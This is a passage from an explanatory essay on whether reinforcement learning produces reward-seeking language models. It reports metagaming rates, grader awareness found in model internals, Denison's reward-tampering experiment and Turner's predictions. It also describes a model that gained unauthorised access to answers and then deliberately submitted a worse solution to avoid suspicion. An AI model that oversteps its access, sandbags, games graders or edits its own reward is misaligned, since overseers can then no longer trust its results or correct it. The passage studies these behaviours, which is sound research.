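In a third test, with a programming task that no one could complete, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not know whether the model in the first row had stopped thinking about graders or had only stopped writing about them, so that result may not be the success it appears to be. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns.

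Researchers can look for unwritten reasoning in a network's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite several system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. According to the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. The card for Claude Fable 5 describes internal representations that distinguish easily exploited tasks from others, and says these representations became more distinct during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

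That last result is the most informative of these because it shows that the representation affected the model's behavior, but it doesn't show what goal the model was pursuing. A student who thinks about the examiner may get better marks and still care mainly about the subject. Højmark and colleagues therefore describe the system card findings as evidence of awareness of graders, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

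The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that valued a high score above everything else might have done this after weighing a perfect score against the risk of losing it. So might a model that wanted approval as a means to something else, or one that had learned to avoid trouble. We can't tell from one episode which explanation is correct.

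None of this evidence tests the claim that more varied training favours reward-seeking, because nobody has varied the number of tasks and measured the grader gap. Researchers have begun to build tools for such tests. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces "trait selection decomposition", a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's trait more or less common. The researchers checked the framework against several reinforcement learning set-ups and hope such measurements will replace the largely verbal arguments about what training selects for.

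### Tampering with the reward itself

There is much less evidence for the more extreme behaviour of the planner with the trash can. In 2024, Anthropic researchers led by Carson Denison trained Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded worse and worse conduct, beginning with flattery. In the last task, the model could edit the code that computed its own reward. Turner, who cites the experiment in support of his view, counts 8 edits to the reward function in 33,000 trials, or about one in 4,000.

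In Denison's experiment, even a model with practice at specification gaming seldom went on to change its reward. But that model is now old, and the experiment tested only one way of pursuing reward. The late o3 checkpoint would have counted as harmless there because it didn't edit any reward code, even though it sided strongly with its grader. A low rate of tampering is also less reassuring at the start of training than at the end, because rewarding even a few edits could make them much more common, as with the robot that pressed its button by accident.

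Turner has stated what would refute two of his predictions. The first is that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a reward optimizer. To refute it, someone would have to demonstrate a system that, in many kinds of task, chooses reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time, without having been taught to maximise reward through instructions or demonstrations. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

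His second prediction is that even if someone demonstrates such a system, its aim will come partly from training on texts about AI systems that crave reward. To refute this, researchers would have to find the same behaviour in a model that was never trained on text about AI, remove the influence of such texts, or show in some other way that reinforcement learning alone was responsible.

The o3 experiment comes closer to Turner's first test than any earlier experiment. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time and left its task unfinished, even though leadership supposedly wanted the task done. But a model might also keep a promise simply because it made one, the pattern appeared in only two honesty tests, and the model did not try to alter the signal. The experiments on models trained to cheat concern programming style, where the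 model can both finish the task and satisfy the grader. Neither result refutes the first prediction, and the second applies only if the first fails.

The o3 results count against a broader claim that many people drew from Turner's essay, that thoughts about reward would have little effect on what trained models do. In at least one large language model, reinforcement learning made behaviour depend much more on beliefs about the grader, even where those beliefs conflicted with what its developers were said to want. Critics who expected training to encourage this were right about that model, but the evidence doesn't support their stronger claim that such models will value reward above everything else. Agents that run past a coin, and language models that learn different things from the same rewarded answers when the instructions differ, are still good evidence that reinforcement learning does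 not produce reward-seekers by definition.

It is still unknown whether o3's concern with its grader was an end or a means, because the experiments always gave the model a grader to please. One test would be to convince a model that its grader still has preferences but can no longer affect the model's training, deployment or anything else the model might care about. The model should then keep following those preferences if it values approval for its own sake, and stop if it sought approval only as a means.
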